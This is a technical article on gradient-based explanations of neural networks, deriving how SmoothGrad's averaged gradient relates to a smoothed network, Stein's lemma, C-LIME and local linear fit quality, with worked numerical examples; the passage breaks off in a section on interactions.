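# Averaged gradients as local linear models of neural networks, and how well they explain behaviour

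## Why is the gradient at a single input a poor guide to what a network does?

An averaged gradient summarizes how a neural network's output responds to its input, taken over many slightly altered copies of that input. Its entries serve as the weights of a local linear model, which approximates the network near one input, such as a photograph or a row of a table, with a constant plus a weighted sum of input changes. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues at Google introduced the best-known version in *SmoothGrad* (2017). Averaging is a fix for an older, simpler method that uses the gradient at the input itself.

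### Scores, gradients and linear approximations

A neural network maps numbers to numbers. An image classifier takes the brightness of every pixel in every colour channel and returns one raw score, or logit, for each class. A final step, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their total. Explanations usually concern the logit, which *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of explanation methods, takes as the quantity to explain. One reason is that a class's probability can rise merely because the scores of other classes fall. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) ran into this problem in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* when they generated images to represent a class, and maximising the logit gave them clearer pictures than maximising the probability.

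The gradient of a logit is a list of slopes, one per input number. Each slope is the rate at which the logit changes when that number changes slightly and the others stay fixed. A colour image of 299 by 299 pixels has 268,203 input numbers, so the gradient has 268,203 entries. A network with several outputs has one gradient per output, and stacking these as rows gives a matrix called the Jacobian. Backpropagation, the algorithm also used in training, computes a whole gradient in one backward pass through the network.

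A gradient yields a linear model straight away. Write x for the input, δ for a change to it and g for the gradient at x. The first-order Taylor approximation is

f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + g · δ

where g · δ means multiplying each slope by the change in its input number and adding up the results. As δ shrinks towards zero, the error vanishes faster than δ does. For a larger change, the error depends on how much the slopes vary along the way. If the network really were linear, with score w · x + b, the gradient would be w everywhere and the approximation would never fail. People can read such a model directly from its weights, and gradient explanations borrow that reading for networks that are not linear.

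### The first gradient explanations

In *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009) proposed using the gradient of the predicted probability to explain a single prediction. A positive entry means that raising the feature raises the probability, and the entry's size gives the strength of the effect. They tested this on a model that predicts whether a chemical compound causes mutations. Across 4,512 test compounds, nine of ten known toxic substructures had positive gradients, and all five known detoxifying substructures had negative ones. Epoxide groups usually make a compound mutagenic, but they don't in steroids, and the gradients for epoxides in steroids were just below zero.

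The plain gradient did well here, but the model was a Gaussian process classifier, a statistical model whose predictions vary smoothly with the input, so the slope at one compound was likely to hold for similar compounds too. Even with this model, Baehrens and colleagues noticed that an outlier in the training data disturbs nearby gradients more than nearby predictions. To fix this, their appendix proposed averaging eight years before SmoothGrad, replacing each gradient with the mean of all gradients in a small box around the point.

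Simonyan and colleagues applied gradients to deep image networks. They trained a convolutional network on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. For each image, they computed the gradient of the top class's score and kept, for each pixel, the largest absolute slope among its three colour channels. In the resulting picture, called a saliency map, bright pixels are those with steep slopes. To test whether the maps located objects, the researchers used them as input to a segmentation program and entered the 2013 ImageNet localisation contest. Their top-5 error was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner. Nobody had trained the network to locate anything, so the gradient must have carried some information about position. Finding the object is a weak test of an explanation, though, because a network may recognise an object by its surroundings.

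Raw gradient maps also tend to highlight scattered pixels with no visible connection to the object. To remove this speckle, Smilkov and colleagues averaged the gradients over many copies of the image, each with different random noise added.

### Exact inside a region, and only there

Most image networks of that period used the ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. As a result, the gradient at an input describes the network exactly, but only in a very small region around that input.

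Consider a network with one hidden layer. It computes z = Wx + b, applies the ReLU to each entry of z, and outputs the weighted sum v · ReLU(z) + c. For any particular input, some entries of z are positive and those neurons are on, while the rest are off. Let D be a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each neuron that is on and a 0 for each that is off. Then ReLU(z) = Dz, and

f(x) = v · D(Wx + b) + c = (vDW) · x + a constant

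As long as no neuron switches, D stays the same and the network is exactly linear, with gradient vDW. *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (Chu, Hu and colleagues, 2018) extends this substitution to any number of layers and proves that such a network is equivalent to a collection of linear classifiers, each governing one convex polytope, a flat-sided region of input space. At a border between regions, some neuron is exactly at zero. Crossing the border changes D and, in general, the gradient.

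These regions are tiny. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, trained fully connected networks on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and measured the distance from sample points to the nearest border. Throughout training, the average distance stayed between about 0.4 and 1.5 divided by the number of neurons. For three hidden layers of 64 neurons each, that is between 0.002 and 0.008. Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2019), in *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks*, found a median distance of 0.0006 in an MNIST network with 98% accuracy, and the 10,000 test images all lay in different regions. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing one pixel by one level on the usual 256-level grey scale moves the input by 0.0039, more than six times that median. A change in one particular direction may well miss the nearest border, though.

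So exactness guarantees almost nothing about inputs that anyone would regard as different from the original. But small regions don't necessarily mean that the slopes change quickly. Crossing one border switches one neuron, which may hardly alter the slopes, and an input could in principle move through thousands of regions while the gradient changes only slightly.

### Slopes that fluctuate

A function of one variable shows how badly things can go. Let

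f(x) = x + 0.1 sin(50x)

The graph of f(x) = x + 0.1 sin(50x) is a straight line of slope 1 with a fine ripple. The ripple never moves the output by more than 0.1, so over any long stretch the function rises at a rate of about 1. Its derivative, however, is 1 + 5 cos(50x), which swings between −4 and 6 and repeats each time x increases by about 0.126. At x = 0 the slope is 6. At x = 0.063 it is −4, which suggests that raising x lowers the output. The slope is negative, opposite to the overall trend, at about 44% of all points.

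Starting from x = 0, the Taylor approximation does as follows:

| Change in x | Actual change in f | Change the gradient predicts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.006 |
| 0.01 | 0.058 | 0.06 |
| 0.1 | 0.004 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 0.97 | 6 |

The gradient here is calculated correctly, but it describes the effect of changing x by 0.01 or less. Using it to predict what happens when x goes from 0 to 1 gives an answer that is wrong by a factor of six.

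Real networks show something similar. Smilkov and colleagues moved in small steps from a photograph towards a copy with random noise too faint for a person to see. The network classified every image on the path correctly, yet the slopes for the red, green and blue values of a chosen pixel changed greatly, even relative to the largest slope in the whole gradient. This example covers only one pixel in one image, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

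*The Shattered Gradients Problem* (Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues, 2017) describes a mechanism that makes gradients differ between nearby inputs. Balduzzi and colleagues fed 256 evenly spaced inputs to untrained ReLU networks that take a single number, and plotted the slope at each input. Neighbouring inputs had similar slopes in a network with one hidden layer, but with 24 layers the slopes looked like white noise. This happens because two inputs share fewer active paths through the network as it deepens, and the correlation between their gradients falls as 1/2^L, where L is the number of layers to the output. At ten layers it is about 0.001. In residual networks, whose skip connections carry a layer's input past the layer, the correlation falls much more slowly, as one over the square root of L with standard normalisation. These results are for untrained networks, and Balduzzi and colleagues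 expected training to reduce the effect, so the formulas are weak evidence of how rough a trained classifier is.

Evidence on trained networks comes mostly from adversarial searches. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, looked for changes to an image that are too small for a person to see and keep the predicted label the same, but alter the importance map as much as possible. They succeeded with every method they tried, on two standard image datasets. Lee and colleagues ran a comparable search on an 18-layer residual network, allowing each pixel to change by at most 8/256. Among 1,024 images with the most distorted gradients they could find, only 42 changed label. An adversary can therefore change the explanation without changing the decision. These worst cases do not show how much an ordinary, random change to the input would alter the explanation.

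Researchers also disagree about what the fluctuations mean. Smilkov and colleagues conjectured that they were "essentially meaningless local variations", but granted that scattered pixels might really be central to the decision. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, argue for the second reading. They trained networks that differed only in how rounded the bend in the ReLU was. On several image datasets, sharper bends produced more fine-grained gradient maps. They argue that the speckle reflects the network's real reliance on fine detail, and that smoothing it away produces a cleaner map of a different function from the one the network computes.

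The noise depends on training as well as architecture. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) illustrates that an ordinary ResNet-50, a common image network, gives noisy maps, while copies trained to withstand adversarial changes to the input give sparse ones. Both findings suggest that the noise is part of the function the network has learned, not an artefact of differentiation. Even so, it may not matter. The ripple in the worked example is real, but anyone asking about changes of size 1 can ignore it.

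### Saturation

In the opposite failure, the gradient is near zero for a feature that matters a great deal. For example, a ReLU network can compute min(x, 5) exactly, as 5 − ReLU(5 − x). This function rises with x up to 5 and is flat after that. At x = 8 the gradient is zero, even though lowering x to 0 would take the output from 5 to 0. A reader who looked only at the gradient might conclude that x is irrelevant.

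*Attributing a deep network's prediction to its input features*, a post on The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog, gives an example using a photograph of a fireboat. A network gave the correct label a probability of 0.999961. Multiplying each pixel value by its gradient and adding up the results, which would account for a linear model's score, gave 0.000046. The largest gradients were on pixels below a bridge, away from the boat. The bloggers also dimmed the photograph step by step and found that the probability rose almost entirely below a fifth of full brightness and was flat above that.

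Much of that flatness comes from the softmax. The slope of a probability p is p(1 − p) times the slope of the class's logit relative to a weighted average of the other logits, and here p(1 − p) is about 0.000039. Dividing 0.000046 by this factor gives roughly 1.2 on the logit scale, which is not negligible. The fireboat example is therefore a strong reason to explain logits rather than probabilities, but weaker evidence of saturation inside the network. Saturation can still occur without a softmax, since min(x, 5) is flat above x = 5 and neurons throughout a network can flatten in the same way.

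Baehrens and colleagues had described a related case, in which the examples of one class lie between two clusters of another. The probability of the middle class peaks at its centre, so the gradient there is zero, even along the direction that decides the label. They pointed out that second derivatives can still identify that direction, though not where the function is completely flat. Averaging gradients can help in a flat region only if the average includes inputs where the function slopes. For min(x, 5) at x = 8, that means lowering x by more than 3.

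### Faithful to the network, or useful to a person

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) distinguishes an explanation's faithfulness, or how accurately it describes what the network does, from its plausibility, or how convincing people find it. The paper calls it dangerous to conflate the two, since an explanation that is convincing but wrong may be the worst outcome. The early case for SmoothGrad rested largely on plausibility. Smilkov and colleagues inspected maps for 200 images and judged them more coherent than the alternatives, but acknowledged that no ground truth existed to check them against.

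To measure how faithful a local linear model is, one can change the input and compare the predicted change in score with the actual one. The result depends on which changes one tries. In the table above, the same slope of 6 is nearly perfect at one scale and useless at another. Sarpong and Commey make the general point that every method of this kind relies on assumptions, including a choice of which inputs count as local, and that its results are meaningful only relative to those assumptions.

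The other question is whether the explanation helps people, for instance to predict what the network will do with the next image or to find out why it fails. A faithful explanation may not help, because a person may be unable to use 268,203 accurate slopes. People may also be satisfied with a clean map that is wrong, so faithfulness and usefulness need separate tests.

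## What does averaging gradients over a neighbourhood compute?

Let x₀ be the input to explain, and let δ be Gaussian noise that adds an independent random amount to each input number, with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The averaged gradient is

ḡ = E[∇f(x₀ + δ)]

where ∇f is the network's gradient and E stands for the mean over all possible noise. SmoothGrad estimates this mean from a finite number of noisy copies. The noise scale σ is part of the definition. The same network has a different averaged gradient at the same input for each σ, which is why Sarpong and Commey want studies to report the noise distribution along with the explanation.

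One can read ḡ as the exact gradient of a smoothed version of the network, as a covariance between the noise and the output, or as the weights of the best linear fit over the neighbourhood.

### The gradient of the smoothed network

Averaging the outputs instead of the gradients gives a new function, the smoothed network:

F(x) = E[f(x + δ)]

If x moves by a small step, every noisy copy moves by the same step, so the change in F is the mean of the changes in f. Dividing by the length of the step and letting it shrink gives

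∇F(x₀) = E[∇f(x₀ + δ)] = ḡ

So the averaged gradient is exactly the gradient of the smoothed network. *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (2020) proves this for SmoothGrad. The argument works if f is Lipschitz, meaning that its output never changes by more than a fixed multiple of the distance the input moves. ReLU networks are Lipschitz. Their gradient is undefined at kinks, but an input with random noise added lands on a kink with probability zero.

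The condition rules out jumps, and a step function shows why this is necessary. Let f(x) be 0 for negative x and 1 for positive x. Its slope is zero everywhere except at the jump, so the averaged gradient is zero for any σ. But the smoothed function rises gradually from 0 to 1, with a slope of about 0.4/σ at x = 0. Averaged gradients therefore miss any hard threshold in a model, such as a split in a decision tree.

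ReLU networks have the same problem with second derivatives. Their gradient is constant within each linear region and jumps at the borders, so the matrix of second derivatives, called the Hessian, is zero almost everywhere and averages to zero. The smoothed network does have curvature, and *SmoothHess* (Torop, Masoomi and colleagues, 2023) estimates the smoothed network's Hessian by averaging products of the noise and the gradients.

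F and f are different functions, so a description that is exact for F may be inaccurate for f. Mehrpanah and colleagues call this discrepancy an "explanation gap" and measure it by comparing how much fine detail the two functions' gradient maps contain.

### Averaging over a kink

The function max(0, x) has slope 1 at positive inputs and slope 0 at negative ones. Its averaged slope is therefore the probability that the noisy input is positive:

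ḡ = P(x₀ + δ > 0) = Φ(x₀/σ)

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The following values use σ = 1.

| x₀ | Gradient | Averaged gradient | Output | Mean output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.01 |
| −1 | 0 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.08 |
| 0 | undefined | 0.50 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.84 | 1 | 1.08 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.98 | 2 | 2.01 |

The same calculation shows how much noise it takes to undo saturation. The function min(x, 5) is flat at x = 8. Its averaged slope there is the probability that the noisy input falls below 5, Φ(−3/σ), which is 0.001 for σ = 1, 0.16 for σ = 3 and 0.38 for σ = 10.

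The one-hidden-layer network described earlier has gradient vDW, where D marks each neuron as on (1) or off (0). Averaging leaves v and W unchanged and replaces each 1 or 0 in D with the probability that the neuron is on. If neuron j has the value zⱼ at x₀ and its row of weights has length ‖wⱼ‖, this probability is Φ(zⱼ/(σ‖wⱼ‖)). It is 1/2 for a neuron exactly at its threshold and near 1 or 0 for a neuron far from it. Deeper networks have no formula this simple, because the noise that reaches later layers is no longer Gaussian. But in any ReLU network, ḡ is the average of the linear regions' gradients, each weighted by the probability that the noisy input lands in that region.

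### Averaging over a ripple

The function sin(kx) has slope k cos(kx). At a noisy input, the slope is

k cos(kx₀ + kδ) = k cos(kx₀) cos(kδ) − k sin(kx₀) sin(kδ)

The second term averages to zero because the noise is symmetric. The mean of cos(kδ) for Gaussian noise is exp(−k²σ²/2), so

ḡ = k cos(kx₀) · exp(−k²σ²/2)

Averaging multiplies the ripple's slope by a damping factor that depends only on kσ. In the earlier example, f(x) = x + 0.1 sin(50x), the straight part keeps its slope of 1 and the ripple's slope shrinks as σ grows.

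| σ | Damping factor | Averaged slope at x = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 6 |
| 0.01 | 0.88 | 5.4 |
| 0.03 | 0.32 | 2.6 |
| 0.05 | 0.04 | 1.2 |
| 0.1 | 0.000004 | 1.00002 |

At σ = 0.1, the averaged slope is 1 to four decimal places at every x. It predicts that f rises by 1 when x goes from 0 to 1, which is close to the actual rise of 0.97. The plain gradient predicted a rise of 6.

*On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour, 2025) generalises this by treating the network as a sum of waves. Taking the gradient multiplies each wave by its frequency k, which exaggerates fine detail, and averaging over added noise suppresses it. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, the combined factor is k · exp(−k²σ²/2), which is largest at k = 1/σ. σ therefore determines which scale of detail counts most in the explanation.

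### Finding the average from outputs alone

The averaged gradient can also come from a calculation that involves no gradients. Take a single input number first, and write q(δ) for the Gaussian density of the noise. Its derivative is −(δ/σ²) q(δ). Integration by parts moves the derivative from the network to the density:

∫ f′(x₀ + δ) q(δ) dδ = −∫ f(x₀ + δ) q′(δ) dδ = (1/σ²) ∫ δ f(x₀ + δ) q(δ) dδ

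The boundary terms vanish because the density falls off much faster than a Lipschitz function can grow. Doing this for each input number in turn gives Stein's lemma:

ḡ = E[δ f(x₀ + δ)] / σ²

Since the noise has mean zero, the expectation on the right is the covariance between the noise and the output. If the output tends to be higher when the noise raises a pixel, that pixel gets a positive weight.

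We can check the identity with the function x³. Its slope is 3x², so its averaged gradient is the mean of 3(x₀ + δ)², which is 3x₀² + 3σ². The other side of the identity is the mean of δ(x₀ + δ)³, divided by σ². When we expand the product, the terms with odd powers of δ average to zero, which leaves 3x₀² times the mean of δ², plus the mean of δ⁴. For Gaussian noise these means are σ² and 3σ⁴, so dividing by σ² gives 3x₀² + 3σ² again. At x₀ = 0 the plain gradient is zero but the averaged gradient is 3σ², because the function rises on both sides of that point.

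So anyone who can query a model can estimate its averaged gradient without seeing its weights. Torop and colleagues note that this is useful when gradients take a lot of computation or are impossible to obtain. The formula also handles jumps, because it differentiates the Gaussian density instead of f. For the step function, it gives 0.4/σ at zero, which is the correct slope of the smoothed function, whereas averaging the gradients gives 0.

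### The best linear fit

Suppose we want the constant a and the weights w that best match the network over the neighbourhood, in the sense of minimising the mean squared error

E[(f(x₀ + δ) − a − w · δ)²]

Setting the derivative with respect to a to zero gives a = E[f(x₀ + δ)] − w · E[δ]. The noise has mean zero, so a is simply the mean output, F(x₀). Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives

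E[δ f(x₀ + δ)] − a E[δ] − E[δδᵀ] w = 0

The middle term is zero. The matrix E[δδᵀ] is σ² times the identity, because the noise is independent across input numbers. So w = E[δ f(x₀ + δ)] / σ², which by Stein's lemma is ḡ. The best local linear model is

f(x₀ + δ) ≈ F(x₀) + ḡ · δ

The constant in the best linear fit is the mean output F(x₀), not f(x₀). For max(0, x) at x₀ = 0 with σ = 1, the best line is 0.40 + 0.5δ, but the function's value at 0 is 0, so the line is off by 0.40 at the input it is meant to explain. Forcing the line to equal f(x₀) at x₀ would leave the best weights unchanged, because adding a constant to the output does not change its covariance with the noise, but it would raise the mean squared error by (F(x₀) − f(x₀))². The choice of constant therefore matters for predicting outputs but not for comparing weights.

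The averaged gradient is the exact gradient of the smoothed network, and it also gives the best linear description of the original network over the neighbourhood. This partly answers the objection that SmoothGrad explains the wrong function, though that description may still be poor if much of the output's variation is nonlinear.

The least-squares result depends on the noise being Gaussian. Baehrens and colleagues, for example, proposed averaging gradients over a small box, which amounts to using uniform noise. For x³ at x₀ = 0, with uniform noise between −1 and 1, the average slope is 1 but the best-fitting line has slope 0.6. This average is still the slope of the smoothed function at x₀, because the argument for the smoothed network holds for any noise distribution that does not depend on the input.

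### SmoothGrad and C-LIME

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, explains a prediction by perturbing the input many times, recording the model's outputs and fitting a simple model to them. Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021) proved in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* that a version of LIME gives the same answer as SmoothGrad, even though LIME never uses gradients. Their version, C-LIME (Continuous LIME), adds Gaussian noise to the input and fits a linear model by least squares. Unlike LIME, it weights all samples equally rather than by their distance from the input, and it has no penalty on complicated explanations.

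The proof combines the two steps derived above: Stein's lemma turns the averaged gradient into a covariance, and calculus shows that the least-squares weights are the same covariance. Agarwal and colleagues allow noise with any invertible covariance matrix Σ, so the noise may be larger for some input numbers than for others, or correlated between them. SmoothGrad and C-LIME then both give Σ⁻¹ cov(a, f(a)), where a is the noisy input. The theorem holds for Lipschitz functions, but Agarwal and colleagues state it for any function. It fails for the step function at zero, where SmoothGrad gives 0 and C-LIME gives 0.4/σ.

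The two methods agree in expectation but differ when the number of samples is finite. Agarwal and colleagues measured the difference on small networks with ten neurons per hidden layer, trained on simulated data, Polish companies' finances and online shopping records. With σ = 1, the two explanations became more similar as the number of samples grew, and about 100 samples were enough for them to agree on all three datasets. These models had at most 15 inputs, so the figure doesn't apply to images.

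A common variant of C-LIME adds a penalty of λ times the squared length of the weights, which changes the solution to (Σ + λI)⁻¹ cov(a, f(a)). With independent noise of equal variance σ², the penalty multiplies every weight by σ²/(σ² + λ), so their ranking still matches SmoothGrad's. The match does not extend to standard LIME, which turns features on and off instead of adding noise to them. For a linear model with weights w, SmoothGrad and C-LIME both return wᵢ for input i, while on/off perturbations return wᵢxᵢ.

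### Matching gradients instead of outputs

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, place both methods in a common framework. An explanation, in their account, is the simple model that minimises some loss over some neighbourhood. C-LIME uses the squared difference in outputs. For SmoothGrad they use a gradient-matching loss, the squared difference between the network's gradient and that of the simple model. A linear model has the same gradient w everywhere, so the loss is

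E[‖∇f(x₀ + δ) − w‖²]

The loss is smallest at w = E[∇f(x₀ + δ)], because the mean minimises the average squared distance to a set of values. This is the first half of their Theorem 1. They add that SmoothGrad becomes the plain gradient as σ goes to zero. In the second half, the noise scales the whole input by a random factor between 0 and 1, and minimising the same loss gives Integrated Gradients, which averages gradients along a straight line from a blank input to the actual one and multiplies the result by the input.

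This derivation does not need Stein's lemma, so it works for noise that isn't Gaussian. It also holds exactly for any finite set of samples. If SmoothGrad and the gradient-matching fit use the same 50 noisy copies, they return identical weights, while C-LIME returns slightly different ones. But matching gradients does not determine the linear model's constant term, because functions that differ by a constant have the same gradient.

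Even when the two losses have the same solution, that solution can look much better under one than the other. In the ripple example at σ = 0.1, the averaged slope has a root-mean-square error of 3.5 relative to the network's slopes, while the line has a root-mean-square error of only 0.07 relative to the network's outputs.

Han and colleagues propose a minimum standard called model recovery, which requires an explanation of a linear model to return the model's weights. They fitted a linear regression to World Health Organization data on life expectancy and explained its predictions for 100 test points. In theory, SmoothGrad, C-LIME and the plain gradient should all pass, and the experiment confirmed this for SmoothGrad and the plain gradient. LIME, Integrated Gradients and three other methods instead returned the weights multiplied by the inputs. This is a weak test for choosing among explanations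 of neural networks, since even the plain gradient passes. Han and colleagues also prove that no single explanation is accurate in every neighbourhood.

### Why the signs have to stay

Saliency maps often show the absolute value of each slope. Taking absolute values after averaging hides only the signs, but taking them before averaging produces a different quantity, and none of the three readings applies to it.

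For the ripple example at σ = 0.1, the mean absolute slope is about 3.2, although the function rises at a rate of 1. Taking absolute values stops the ripple's positive and negative slopes from cancelling, so more noise doesn't help. For f(x) = −x, the mean absolute slope is 1, which has the wrong sign. Han and colleagues exclude such unsigned methods from their framework because weights that are never negative can't recover a model that has negative weights.

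Averaging squared slopes has a similar effect. The mean of a squared slope equals the square of the mean slope plus the variance of the slope. In the ripple example that is 1 + 12.5 = 13.5, and nearly all of it comes from the ripple.

Averaging squared gradients still has an advantage. In their paper on spectral properties, Mehrpanah and colleagues point out that a signed average can miss part of the function when the noise is symmetric. For x² at zero, the averaged slope is zero for every σ, even though moving x in either direction changes the output. The averaged squared slope is 4σ², which reflects this dependence. They also derive a formula in which noise damps fine detail in the squared average, but the formula fails for sin(kx), whose mean squared slope settles at k²/2 as σ grows. The squared average measures how sensitive the output is to an input, including sensitivity due to fine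 ripples. Only the signed average shows which way the output tends to change and can serve as the weights of a linear model.

### Does SmoothGrad smooth the gradient?

Seo, Choe and colleagues (2018), in *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative*, reached a conclusion that appears to contradict all this: "SmoothGrad does not make the gradient of the score function smooth." They expanded the gradient at a noisy input as a Taylor series around x₀ and averaged over the noise. Odd powers of the noise average to zero and even powers do not. For a single input number, the result is

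ḡ = f′(x₀) + (σ²/2) f‴(x₀) + (σ⁴/8) f⁽⁵⁾(x₀) + …

Seo and colleagues found that this formula contains only the original gradient and higher derivatives. They argued that it would also contain a term for the smoothing if SmoothGrad smoothed the gradient.

But the higher derivatives are what does the smoothing. Differentiating sin(kx) twice multiplies it by −k², so the series for a ripple becomes

ḡ = f′(x₀) · [1 − k²σ²/2 + (k²σ²/2)²/2 − …]

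The bracket is the power series of exp(−k²σ²/2), the same damping factor as before. For x³ the series has only one correction term and gives 3x₀² + 3σ², which is also the correct average. So the full series agrees with the smoothing identity wherever it converges to the average.

Their theorem rests on stronger assumptions than the identity does, and these matter for real networks. It cuts the series off at a finite order, with a remainder that depends on the size of the next derivative. This is accurate when σ is small compared with the scale on which the gradient varies, but averaging then changes the gradient little. For the ripple at σ = 0.1, the terms in the bracket are 1, −12.5, 78, −326 and so on, reaching about 30,000 in size before they shrink. They sum to 0.000004, so stopping after the first few terms gives a value far from the true one.

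The theorem also requires f to have several continuous derivatives, but a ReLU network isn't differentiable at its kinks. Away from the kinks, all its derivatives beyond the first are zero, so according to the series, averaging would have no effect at any σ. For max(0, x) at x₀ = 1, the series would give an average gradient of 1, but the true average at σ = 1 is 0.84. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that most modern networks are only piecewise differentiable and reply that a general neural network can closely approximate any smooth function. But two functions can have nearly equal outputs and very different higher derivatives, so a series that holds for the smooth function need not hold for the network. Seo and colleagues also assume that every noisy input stays inside a ball on which the derivatives are bounded, but Gaussian noise is unbounded, so with enough samples some will fall outside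 any ball.

Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks*, reach the opposite conclusion from Seo and colleagues. They treat SmoothGrad as a random-sampling estimate of the smoothed network's gradient. Their general theory assumes that the smoothing density is zero outside some bounded region. A Gaussian doesn't meet this assumption, but it falls off so quickly that, for Lipschitz networks, the average gradient still equals the gradient of the smoothed network.

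Averaging also limits how fast the gradient can change. If the length of the network's gradient never exceeds G, moving the input by a distance r changes the averaged gradient by at most about 0.8Gr/σ. This follows from differentiating the Gaussian density, as in Stein's lemma. Agarwal and colleagues give the same limit with 0.5 in place of 0.8. That constant is too small, because the averaged slope of |x|, for which G = 1, changes at a rate of about 0.8/σ at zero. The plain gradient of a ReLU network has no such limit, because it can jump whenever the input crosses a border between regions.

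## How much local behaviour does the linear model capture, and what does it miss?

The best linear fit over a neighbourhood may still be a poor fit. To measure how poor, split the network's output at a noisy input into three parts:

f(x₀ + δ) = F(x₀) + ḡ · δ + r(δ)

The first part is the mean output, the second is the linear part, and r(δ) is the remainder. Least squares leaves a remainder that averages to zero and has no correlation with any entry of the noise, since otherwise different weights would fit better. The linear part and the remainder are therefore uncorrelated, and their variances add up:

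Var f = σ²‖ḡ‖² + Var r

The term σ²‖ḡ‖² is the variance of ḡ · δ, because each input number contributes its squared weight times σ². Dividing it by the total gives the local R-squared, the share of the output's variance that the linear model accounts for:

R² = σ²‖ḡ‖² / Var f

R² is 1 if the network is exactly linear over the neighbourhood, and 0 if no linear model does better than a constant. Each value applies to one output, one input and one noise scale. Computing it takes little extra work, because the forward pass before each backward pass already gives the output at that noisy copy of the input.

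*Faithful to What?* (2025) applies the same ratio to a network's whole input domain and calls it the linearity score. It warns that the best linear surrogate may lose the components of the function that make the network accurate. The local ratio has the same limitation, since a remainder with 5% of the variance could still determine which of two classes with similar scores the network predicts.

### When gradients agree

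The Gaussian Poincaré inequality relates R² to the gradients alone. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ,

Var f ≤ σ² E[‖∇f(x₀ + δ)‖²]

In words, a function with small gradients can't vary much. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026), a textbook, notes that the inequality extends to Lipschitz functions, which include ReLU networks. *Lecture Notes on "Random Matrices"* (2020) points out that the number of inputs doesn't appear in it, so it is no weaker for a photograph than for a table with ten columns. Substituting it into the formula for R² gives a lower bound:

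R² ≥ ‖ḡ‖² / E[‖∇f(x₀ + δ)‖²]

The denominator equals ‖ḡ‖² plus the mean squared distance of the individual gradients from ḡ, so the linear model is guaranteed to fit well when gradients across the neighbourhood are similar. If they are identical, that distance is zero and the fit is perfect. If the mean squared distance equals ‖ḡ‖², the bound is 0.5.

The linear model may also fit well when the gradients disagree. We can split the output's variation by polynomial degree into a linear component, a quadratic one, and so on. For Gaussian noise, these components are uncorrelated, and so are their gradients. A component of degree k contributes its variance to Var f, but k times its variance to σ² E[‖∇f‖²]. For example, δ² − σ² has variance 2σ⁴. Its slope is 2δ, with mean square 4σ², and multiplying by σ² gives 4σ⁴, twice the variance. Fine ripples need polynomials of very high degree, so they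 affect gradients far more than outputs.

The remainder has no linear component, so all of it counts at least twice. This raises the lower bound on R² from b, as given above, to 2b/(1 + b). If b is 0.5, R² is at least 2/3.

### Kinks and thresholds

For max(0, x) at x₀ = 0 with σ = 1, the averaged slope is 0.5, so the linear part has variance 0.25. The output's total variance is 0.34, so R² is about 0.73. The squared slope is 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, so its mean is 0.5 and the lower bound on R² is 0.25/0.5 = 0.5.

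Moving the input away from the kink changes the fit as follows. For this function, the lower bound always equals the averaged slope, because the slope is always 0 or 1 and both numbers equal their squares.

| x₀ | Averaged slope and lower bound | R² | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| −1 | 0.16 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.21 |
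| 2 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.07 |

The errors at −2 and 2 are the same size, but R² is 0.09 at −2 and 0.99 at 2. At −2 the output is nearly always zero, so there is little variance to explain, and most of it comes from the rare noisy inputs that cross the kink. R² can therefore be low even when the error is small, so it helps to report both.

A line fits a threshold less well than a kink. Suppose the output rises from 0 to 1 over a distance w much smaller than σ. If the input is at the threshold, the best line captures about 64% of the variance, however steep the rise. The lower bound is about 0.4w/σ, which approaches zero as the rise steepens, so it gives almost no information here. If the threshold is 2σ away from the input, R² falls to 0.13. Someone reading the weights would expect the output to increase gradually, but the line predicts 0.13 at the threshold and the actual output is 1 just beyond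 it.

### Ripples

For the function x + 0.1 sin(50x) with σ = 0.1, the averaged slope is 1, which matches the function's linear trend. The linear term has variance 0.01 and the ripple has variance 0.005, so R² is about 0.67 and the linear model misses the third of the variance that comes from the ripple. The mean squared slope is 13.5, which gives a lower bound on R² of only 0.07.

The bound stays at 0.07 for larger neighbourhoods, even though the fit improves. At σ = 1, the trend dominates and R² is 0.995, but the slopes fluctuate as much as before. Measuring how much gradients vary can therefore greatly understate how well a linear model fits.

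### Interactions and cancelling slopes

The product x₁x₂ is the simplest interaction. Its gradient is (x₂, x₁), so the slope for each input is the value of the other. Around the origin, each input is positive as often as negative, so both slopes average to zero for every σ. The linear model therefore predicts a constant, and R² and its lower bound are both 0, although the output has variance σ⁴.

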